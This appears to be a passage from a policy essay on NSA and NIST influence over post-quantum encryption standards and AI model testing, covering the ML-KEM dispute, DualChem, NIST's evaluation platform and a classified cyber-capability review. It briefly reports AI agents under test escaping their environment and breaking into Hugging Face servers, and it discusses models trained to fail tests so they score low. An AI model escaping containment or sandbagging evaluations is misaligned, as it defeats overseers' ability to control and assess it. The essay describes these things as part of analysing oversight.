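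The NSA has this kind of purchasing power. It sets the encryption rules for US national security systems, and suppliers want a published specification to build to. Those rules call for ML-KEM and do not require a hybrid. The draft's early rationale was that some users needed a non-hybrid option. Bernstein called this rationale circular in *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*. He added that if the rationale referred to NSA purchasing, it conflicted with the IETF's policy of working against mass surveillance.

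Supporters answered that publishing a method is different from recommending it. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, posted in a mailing-list thread in July 2026, Dukhovni (2026) noted that the document would be informational, not on the IETF's standards track, and would carry no recommendation. It would only give people who had chosen ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to use it. Rich Salz of the internet company Akamai agreed that the IETF's job was to explain how to do something, not to publish only the best option. Theodore Ts'o, a former chair of another IETF group, thought people who disliked the option could leave it out of their products.

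Tanja Lange, another cryptographer who opposed publication, expected buyers to take any IETF document as an endorsement, whatever its label. Private buyers had treated the government's approval of DES in much the same way. But refusing to publish the document would not have stopped companies from using the method, since they had already registered the necessary codes and written software. For that reason, a participant in another thread, *NSA up to their old tricks*, thought a refusal would be only symbolic.

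Some supporters also argued that suspicion of the NSA should not affect the decision. Dukhovni quoted Nico Williams, another participant, as saying that distrust of the agency "is not a technical argument". That is true of ML-KEM's mathematics, which anyone can study, but it is less convincing about dropping a second layer of protection, whose value depends partly on whether somebody might be hiding an attack. Bernstein's evidence shows that the NSA has weakened standards before and has influence over this one, but not that it knows of a weakness in ML-KEM. If it did, prescribing ML-KEM for American military secrets would be a serious risk, because another country might also learn to break it.

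IETF groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than majority vote. A group's chairs judge whether it has considered the objections and broadly supports going ahead. The chairs found enough support to take up the draft in April 2025, but not enough to publish it after a first call for final comments that November. According to Andrew Lee, an opponent of the draft, responses to a second call were 22 to 21 against publication. He also reported that an NSA employee, posting to the mailing list for the first time, had supported publication from an agency email address.

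A third call ended on 8 July 2026, and this time the chairs declared rough consensus. They put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who had already taken part or had shown expertise. This excluded many of the people either side might have recruited just for the call, and one participant in the July thread believed both sides had tried to stack the vote. When a European Commission official asked how the chairs had counted and weighed the replies, the chairs refused to release a more detailed analysis, so outsiders could read every message but could not reproduce the judgment. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, considered the decision defensible but criticized this refusal.

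For 30 days from October 2025, the chairs also held Bernstein's messages to the group's list for approval, citing disruptive behaviour. When a later objection of his did not appear, he suspected that they were still censoring him. A commenter on Slashdot said it was missing because Bernstein had sent it from an address that was not subscribed to the list.

In the final round, Jacob Appelbaum, a security researcher, objected that ML-KEM could reveal output from a computer's random-number generator to the other side of a connection, which would be dangerous if the generator had a trap door. Salz replied that this problem was not specific to using ML-KEM alone; a hybrid also contains ML-KEM. The chairs had a warning added to the draft, with a reference to research on Dual_EC_DRBG. On 30 July the IESG, the committee that approves IETF documents, asked for final comments by 13 August.

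The IETF endorsed hybrids more strongly. In August it published Kwiatkowski's *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* on its standards track and marked the most common hybrid as recommended. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) cites the internet company Cloudflare's figure that 73 percent of human traffic to its network already used post-quantum encryption, and advises websites to turn on the hybrid. Hybrids therefore remain in use on the public web despite the NSA's preferences.

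On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster. The NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Days earlier the AI company Anthropic had published an attack on structured lattices, the family of problems behind ML-KEM. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin 2026), the company said that the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in such lattices. The NSA did not change its lattice-based standards.

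This attack strengthens the case for hybrids less than it might appear to, because it needs a quantum computer, and one powerful enough to run it could also break the elliptic-curve half. That half is useful against an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers. Latacora suspects that the undisclosed discoveries concern elliptic curves, which would make that half less useful as a backup. But dig points out that the NSA has excluded the curves in question from its approved list since 2016, so their appearance in the new warning may mean little.

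The agencies did not describe the discoveries, so outside cryptographers had to guess which methods were at risk. Suppliers to national security systems can less easily wait for an explanation, because the NSA's next deadline for adopting its approved algorithms is 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

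## How US government guidance shapes AI evaluation methods

NIST's guidance on testing AI models is voluntary, and NIST cannot set deadlines for AI developers as the NSA can for companies that supply encryption to national security agencies. DES was also voluntary for most private firms, but it spread through government purchasing and other institutions' rules. NIST's AI guidance can spread the same way.

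### How a voluntary framework gains force

In a law enacted in January 2021, Congress told NIST to write a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. NIST published the guide, called the AI Risk Management Framework, two years later. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organization decides who is responsible for its AI systems, works out whom each system could affect and how, tests for the risks it has found, and decides which of them to reduce or accept. NIST asked organizations to choose suitable tests themselves, record any risks they could not measure, and include assessors who had not built the system.

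Governments can use NIST's framework when they buy AI. In September 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to build on the framework in writing guidelines for buying generative AI, which produces text or images. The order gave companies that wanted to sell to the state a reason to learn the framework.

Contracts can make guidance mandatory. The Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST's cybersecurity guidance. AI guidance may also become mandatory this way. Congress has directed the department to create a security framework for the AI it buys, and *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that the department will probably consider NIST's AI documents when it does so. The prediction is based on the department's past practice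 and mainly concerns NIST's newer cybersecurity guidance for AI, not the 2023 framework.

State legislators have cited the framework in law. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, as first passed, required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to have a reasonable risk management programme. It listed NIST's framework as one of the standards for judging what was reasonable. A 2025 Texas law gives companies a defence if they discover their own violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's supplement to the framework on generative AI.

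These laws give companies a reason to record how they follow NIST's advice, because the records may later help show that they took reasonable care. Some companies also use the framework to reassure customers. In 2025 Workday, which sells software for managing employees, announced that an outside firm had attested to its use of the framework. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, so the value of such an attestation depends on how carefully the outside firm checked.

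Both states also accept other recognized frameworks, so companies can choose an alternative to NIST's. But both refer to the latest version of NIST's text, so when NIST revises it, the standard in state law can change without a vote in either legislature.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

NIST does much of its work on testing advanced AI through a centre that has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after President Biden issued an executive order on AI, to develop the science of AI safety and spread good practice. NIST also formed a consortium to support the institute, with more than 280 member organizations according to a later NIST notice in the *Federal Register*. In 2024 the institute published draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models.

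In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Robertson reported in *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* that the centre would no longer focus on safety in general and that one of its new tasks was to "ensure US dominance" of AI standards. Its stated priorities became cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, the capabilities of foreign models, and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

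The institute's work changed less than its new name suggested. It had already tested models for national security risks, and the renamed centre continued to do so through voluntary agreements with developers. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the "continued emphasis on voluntary testing and evaluation", the trade publication CIO Dive reported. The change had more effect on subjects outside national security, such as discrimination, which had previously counted as part of safety.

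In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration applied the same priorities to the framework itself and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In the 2023 text, NIST had asked organizations to prioritize diversity and inclusion among the people who manage AI risks, and in its supplement on generative AI it had treated misinformation as a risk to measure. Companies could still test for misinformation after such a revision, but those that did so only because customers or courts might expect them to follow NIST would have less reason to continue.

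The Action Plan still kept some political content in government testing by telling the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI evaluated several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and NIST's description of the centre's work lists "measuring foreign political bias in models" among its tasks. In both cases the administration was deciding which faults in a model should be officially measured.

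On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the federal government now preferred the new term in official documents and communications. By late October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

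This change seems to have affected the centre's vocabulary more than its priorities. Under its previous name, the centre had already planned studies of "AI-driven productivity", and in November it published draft guidance on "SI-driven uplift". The research partnership behind its new chemistry benchmark began in February 2025, under the AI Safety Institute, and continued through both renamings.

### DualChem

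On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, a benchmark on chemistry that has both beneficial and harmful uses. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. The two worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory and a private company do research together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) draws mainly on interviews with Scale's staff to describe the work.

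Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, said the company asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale contributed its skill in building tests, and the government contributed its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring experts together. The government therefore influenced what Scale measured before anyone had written a question. A company hoping for more government work had good reason to start where its partner wanted, so the government did not have to forbid benchmarks on other subjects.

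Experts selected DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Many older safety tests use obviously harmful requests, so a model can do well by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. DualChem's questions are more ambiguous, because a student or an industrial chemist might ask them for ordinary reasons. A model has to weigh the benefit of answering against the risk.

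Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models. They typically answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models' judgments of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

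With 600 questions, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the typical and the best models. If the questions were a random sample from a much larger set, the standard error of a 67 percent score would be

√(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. The usual 95 percent margin is about twice that, or just under four points either way, while the gap is 17 points. Two models a couple of points apart would be much harder to rank. The calculation also covers only the luck of which questions appear in the test, and cannot show whether the experts chose the right kind of question.

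The accuracy scores measure how well a model answers questions, but they are easy to misread as a measure of danger. Sehwag said the team wanted to learn how much "uplift" a novice could get from a model, meaning help beyond what the person could already manage. Uplift also depends on whether the novice can understand and act on the answers, and on how much the novice could have learned from a textbook or a search engine. A high score is a warning that the model may be useful to a novice, but measuring uplift requires a comparison with people who do not have the model.

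Scale withheld the test data so that developers could not train their models on it. Fenkell explained that models "overfit" to widely available tests, meaning they learn the particular questions without improving at the underlying skill. This is a sound reason for secrecy, and publishing a collection of sensitive chemistry questions and answers would also be risky. But secrecy leaves outsiders in a position like that of the engineers who asked about the S-boxes in 1976. Outsiders can read the scores and a general description of the method, but they cannot check for badly worded questions or wrong answers in the scoring key.

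Scale also has a commercial interest in the method. It sells testing systems to governments and companies, and Fenkell said it could build similar tests "over and over again" for any subject the government cared about. He left it to the government to analyze the results and make any policy decisions. That division is sensible, but officials who rely on one contractor's tests will need enough expertise to notice what the tests miss.

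### The platform of July 2026

Another part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, has taken a broader approach. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for testing AI models. Under the programme's plan (NIST, 2026), data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and scores them all by the same measures.

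NIST's platform addresses two common problems by having an organization independent of the developer run the test and by keeping the data hidden. A developer that tests its own model can choose favourable conditions, such as allowing several attempts at each question, so its score may look better than a competitor's for reasons unrelated to the models. A developer may also have trained its model on the test questions, perhaps by accident, since public benchmarks end up in the web pages that developers collect for training.

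The first three tasks involve analyzing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's announcement. They have little to do with the weapons risks that CAISI focuses on. The platform launched with these three tests and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases and eventually run hundreds of tests on leading commercial, academic and openly available models. It has given no dates for the phases because the timing depends on its capacity and on how many people take part.

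NIST publishes the results on a leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty. Submitting a model is voluntary, but a public ranking may put pressure on companies that stay out, especially if buyers begin to ask for a NIST score. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns that a model's results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a score is not an endorsement. As with DES, buyers may still treat a high rank as official approval.

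Data providers propose the tasks, so NIST has less control over the subject of these tests than the government had over DualChem, but NIST still decides which proposals to accept. In the early phases it will choose data providers by how easily it can add their tests and by the tests' expected impact, whereas it will queue models in the order they arrive. A field whose data are messy or whose results need human judgment may therefore get an official test later than one with clean images and clear answers.

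### Guidance on methods

CAISI and its predecessor have also written advice for people who run their own tests. In early 2026 the centre published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models, and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and that the centre hoped evaluators would adopt its recommendations voluntarily.

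The draft takes evaluators through three stages: deciding what they want to learn and picking a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Executive Gov, a news site on the federal government, summarized the draft's advice on when to use benchmarks. They work best for structured tasks with stable answers that a computer can check. They work less well where quality is a matter of opinion, conditions keep changing, or a person works alongside the AI. This advice could keep a busy purchasing officer from choosing a customer-service system by its score on a mathematics exam.

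NIST has been more specific about statistics. Many evaluators simply report the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly. NIST has recommended generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods that can estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, if *p* is the probability that a given AI model answers a given question correctly, then

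log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

An AI model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about a 73 percent chance when its ability is one unit higher. The method treats the test questions as a sample from a wider set, so it can estimate how the model would do on similar questions it has not seen, and how uncertain that estimate is.

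Executive Gov reported that these methods can measure uncertainty more precisely than the simpler ones still in common use, if the analyst specifies them correctly. A wrong assumption about how the questions relate to each other can produce a precise but misleading result. Buyers and journalists also find a percentage easier to understand. If NIST's preference became the norm, small groups without a statistician might have more trouble getting their results taken seriously.

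On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published the initial public draft of Special Publication 2400-801 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft covers how to measure what AI assistance adds to people's performance. The public can comment until 22 February 2027.

The basic way to measure uplift is to give a task to one group of people with the AI system and to a similar group without it, then subtract the second group's score from the first's. Ideally, researchers assign people to the groups at random. Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with the system and 20 of 100 without it. The estimated uplift is ten percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 percent margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the system may have made no difference. Researchers can run hundreds of benchmark questions on a model in an afternoon, but for an uplift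 study they have to recruit, train and pay people, and the model may be out of date by the time the study ends.

The results of such studies can also depend on who takes part and which tools the comparison group can use. Experts may gain little from a system that helps beginners a great deal. A comparison group with access to a search engine will usually do better than one without it, which makes the AI's contribution look smaller. Official advice on these choices could therefore affect whether people regard the same model as a dangerous aid to a novice or a modest improvement on existing tools.

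NIST uses the word for ordinary work as well as for dangerous knowledge. The centre plans to measure productivity across a range of tasks, and in March 2026 NIST (2026) announced a research collaboration to inform voluntary standards on measuring the effects of AI, including on worker productivity. A method that suits office work may not suit weapons research, where an ethical study cannot let participants complete the real task and must use harmless substitutes.

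### Common methods and lost alternatives

The main argument for official guidance is that it makes test results comparable. If every developer uses its own questions, prompts and scoring, a buyer cannot tell whether one model is safer than another or was just given an easier test. Researchers also need consistent methods to follow changes over time. NIST is well placed to provide them because it does not sell models. Publishing drafts for comment also lets outsiders find mistakes before people rely on the final text, as happened with the NSA's signature method.

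The argument against government guidance is that AI testing is young, and an early official method could become entrenched before anyone knows whether it is the best one. Some NSA officials thought a single cipher standard might drive out its rivals, and a recommended AI test could do the same if companies focus on the risks it measures and funders lose interest in other approaches.

Recent work on biology benchmarks shows how quickly a test can become outdated. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well each question still distinguished between models. They used item response theory, which is closely related to the statistical method that NIST recommends. Many tasks were no longer informative. A question that every model answers correctly, for example, can't show which is most capable. The remaining differences came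 from a smaller set of hard tasks, on which recent models had improved most and which the researchers thought more relevant to real risks. A state or agency that had written one of the older tests into its rules would now be requiring companies to collect scores that have little value.

This problem affects NIST's documents less than it affects a fixed benchmark, because most of their advice is about how to choose, run and report a test, and an evaluator can apply that advice to new questions each year. DualChem is a fixed benchmark. The best models still miss about a third of its questions, but Scale will need to replace or extend the set as models improve, and scores from the old and new versions will not be directly comparable.

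### Evidence of adoption

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all agreed to let the centre examine their models for national security risks before release, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. The agreements predate the 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, under which the government also runs classified tests. They are good evidence that the largest American developers accept the centre as a tester, but they do not show that those developers have changed their own tests to match its published advice.

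There is less evidence about the published methods. Executive Gov reported that organizations increasingly use automated benchmarks to decide which AI systems to buy and deploy, but they were doing so before NIST issued its draft, so the trend may have prompted the guidance rather than resulted from it. Scale's tests of 30 models with DualChem show that the benchmark works on many systems, but Scale ran the tests itself. The evidence of influence would be stronger if developers began to report DualChem scores or if an agency rejected a model because of one. The draft on uplift is too new to have had much effect.

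NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework has had more time to be adopted, and the strongest sign of adoption is that state laws cite it. But a citation in a statute proves only that legislators trusted the document. A company can satisfy a lawyer by writing policies under the framework's four headings without changing its engineers' tests.

NIST's capacity may also limit its influence. CIO Dive reported in 2025 that businesses would look to the agency for guidance on AI, but that proposed budget cuts and the loss of important staff had raised doubts about whether it could meet the demand. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall, the centre's director, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and that NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. AI changes fast, so guidance on it needs frequent revision. If the centre cannot keep up, companies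 and courts may be left relying on methods that its own staff would no longer recommend.

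## Classified testing of AI models and the NSA's role

NIST publishes drafts of its advice on testing AI models for public comment. Since June 2026 the US government has also been developing a classified test, with the NSA in the leading role. The test measures a model's cyber capabilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. A model that crosses a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for early access.

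### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump created the scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave three departments 60 days to set it up: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the director of the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult NIST but did not need its agreement. In 1987 Congress had done the opposite for federal encryption standards, putting NIST in charge and making the NSA an adviser.

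The three departments build and maintain the benchmark together, but the NSA's director sets the threshold. The director must first consult the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and the national cyber director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House.

The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. It has the departments "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. This could mean that the director only sets the threshold, with no named official to apply it, or that the director does both. The ambiguity matters because a model's score can depend on how long testers spend with it and which tools they give it, so whoever applies the threshold has to use judgment.

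Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the models to "other trusted partners". These partners receive a model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers have the same tool. The public may have to wait longer than the partners. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the discussion forum LessWrong, the one major difference between the order and a leaked draft that Trump had declined to sign is that the draft allowed 90 days.

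Trump also included a clause under which nothing in the section on testing authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and another part of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had ignored the clause.

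The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. Participating companies could face probing questions about how they had built and trained their models. The government would also collect sensitive details that foreign spies might want to steal.

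The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or act against its developer's instructions, without crossing the threshold. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, which includes making models act on human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

The NSA may also have to do more of the work than the order suggests. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, described CISA as "in tatters" after the agency lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Trump provided no new money for the testing, so agencies had to pay for it from their existing budgets.

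### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power, export controls, to take two AI models off the market. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a directive to Anthropic. *Complaint* (2026), filed by the nonprofit Protect Democracy in a lawsuit over the testing scheme, says the company had ninety minutes to comply. It also alleges that the government had never before used this export authority to control access to an AI model.

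The directive was meant to prevent foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, including Americans, because a company that sells access over the internet can't easily check every customer's nationality, and certainly not in ninety minutes.

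Mythos 5 returned first, but only for organizations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners. On 30 June the bureau lifted all the controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return the next day.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited a release without a public directive to do so. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of government-vetted organizations.

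Critics on the right and the left concluded that the scheme was not really voluntary. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning technology policy group Foundation for American Innovation, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, later described the finished framework as voluntary "in name only".

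The events of June support a slightly weaker conclusion, that developers had a strong reason to cooperate with the review regardless of the order's clause on licensing. Under a licensing system, releasing a model without permission is illegal. A developer could decline this review and still release its model lawfully, but it now knew that the government could force the model off the market within hours. The Anthropic case doesn't show that the government punishes companies for refusing a review, because officials had not yet finished the framework and Anthropic had not had a chance to refuse it. Some developers may even prefer an early review if it makes a sudden withdrawal after launch less likely.

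The 2026 export controls also avoided the main difficulty with Joseph Meyer's theory that publishing a paper could count as an export, because Anthropic was selling the use of a working system. That looks more like exporting cipher equipment, which the government could still control, although the comparison is inexact because a model's answers are also text.

### The halt to model reports

Around the same time, the administration reportedly told NIST's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed this claim on 10 June from a news report that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

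Later events fit this account. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped. By November the centre had "stopped publishing its research", the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That description is too broad if it includes guidance on methods, because the centre, by then called CAISSI, published its draft on measuring uplift later that month. The DualChem scores had appeared by then, but Scale AI published them.

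Guidance on methods can't replace reports on individual models. A company or university can use the centre's advice to run its own tests, but usually only after a model's release and without knowing what the government knows about the threats. A legislator who wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous learns little from advice on how to design a study. Without the model reports, outsiders also can't check whether the centre follows its own recommendations.

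The centre's agreements with developers had never guaranteed publication. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The administration could therefore stop the reports without changing the agreements or asking Congress.

In November the Associated Press also reported that officials had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

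Critics feared that political officials might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Both predictions could prove right, since a centre that depends on the White House for money has less freedom to publish what the White House dislikes. An informal arrangement is also hard for Congress to examine because there may be no written order setting out who can direct the staff.

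### The unpublished framework

The three departments finished their framework for working with developers by the August deadline. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters it was complete but would not describe its contents. The official acknowledged it was unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

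The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would see the details. A smaller company deciding whether to build a powerful model may therefore not know what the government will ask of it. Customers who are not trusted partners also cannot find out why a competitor received a model before they did.

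On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the abuse of government power, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal basis for the scheme. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. It received nothing in reply and sued two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau on 1 September.

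The nonprofit argued that independent researchers needed the framework for their work. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident on 26 August. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done. Researchers could use these accounts to look for ways to prevent another escape, but they could not find out whether the government's reviewers tested for the same behaviour.

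The government seemed at first to be cooperating. In mid-September it handed over 132 pages, although the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in his post *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that this was only "very partly" true. Protect Democracy also narrowed its request, which The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as part of an agreement with the government.

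On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The letter and its index of the withheld documents are summarized in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records came to 60 pages:

| Records withheld | Pages | Dates | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
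| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies to information that the government has properly classified, but the official said in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or the official may have been wrong. In the letter, the government warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of early November.

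According to the government's description in the index, officials were telling AI companies by 25 June which partners could have early access to a covered model, so they were running part of the system five weeks before they finished the framework. They had drawn the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted by the companies, which may have given a developer's existing customers an advantage over other organizations.

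The index gives less information about the scheme's legal basis, for which the government pointed to only one document, a draft of the order from nine days before Trump signed the final version. The draft included a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose 1978 opinion had rejected licensing for cryptography papers. The government is withholding that discussion too, so outsiders cannot tell whether its lawyers had similar doubts about AI models.

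### The NSA's access to models

On 27 August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wants the agency to have access to all models. Kosiba did not identify the companies in the programme. Access to all models would go beyond the order, under which developers hand over only covered models. The NSA has a practical reason to want it, since the agency cannot be sure that a model falls below the threshold without testing it, but it would also give an intelligence agency many harmless models.

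The NSA wants to use commercial AI as well as test it. Bennet (2026) reports in *Tim Kosiba* that Kosiba said the agency's discussions with developers were in line with a White House directive on AI adoption. On 5 June Trump had instructed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

These two interests can conflict, much as the NSA's two missions did when it advised on the Data Encryption Standard. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help the agency both protect American computers and break into foreign ones. Early access could give the NSA such a model up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it. The order requires the government to accept appropriate restrictions on how it uses the models, but Trump left the details to the framework. The order also set up a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate repairs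 to software flaws, and the NSA helped form it. The published text does not establish whether the agency must report every flaw it finds during a review.

A later report, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), suggests that the NSA has considerable influence over releases. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name his sources or the models, so it is hard to tell how many releases the reviews affected apart from the known cases in June. If the government is rejecting models, however, developers are treating its opinion as a decision, even though the order does not require them to obey it.

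According to the same report, the administration tried to restrain research as well as releases. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and NIST's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had agreed.

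On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat. The announcement gave some of the details that the NSA had left out of its warning three days earlier. The White House itself circulated the companies' statement, which also shows that the administration had not kept the subject entirely secret. VandeHei considered the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking".

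### The case for secrecy

Scale kept DualChem's questions private so that developers could not train their models on them, and the government has the same reason to keep its own test questions private. If the questions were published, a developer could also train a model to fail them and so score below the threshold while keeping most of its abilities. The government has more reason than most testers to worry about this, because a low score spares the developer a review.

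Publication could also help attackers. A realistic test of cyber skills may include techniques or software flaws that few people know about. A criminal could even use the scores to learn which model is best at breaking into computers. This danger is greatest just before a release, when the companies and agencies that the model could harm have not had time to prepare.

The NSA's expertise is another argument for involving it, despite its secrecy. VandeHei said it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack leading models as a determined opponent might. Its specialists may know of methods that no civilian tester would think to include. The secret design rules for DES, for instance, made the cipher stronger.

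But an IBM designer explained those rules publicly only after twenty years. Protect Democracy pointed out that developers now release new models every few weeks or months. By the time the government could safely disclose how it had tested a model, few people might still be using it, and customers would have made their decisions without that information.

These arguments also justify hiding the questions much better than they justify hiding the rest of the testing. On its AITE platform, NIST keeps the test data hidden but publishes each model's scores. The government could similarly publish results once software companies had fixed the flaws a model found. The framework's procedures seem even less sensitive. Knowing how a company applies to become a trusted partner or how it can challenge a decision gives an AI developer no obvious way to cheat.

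Secrecy can also make the results harder for developers to use. The departments may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the LessWrong commentary noted that most staff at AI companies lack security clearances. If the NSA finds that a model is dangerous because of a classified technique, it may be unable to tell the engineers who could fix the problem.

### The proposal for outside assessors

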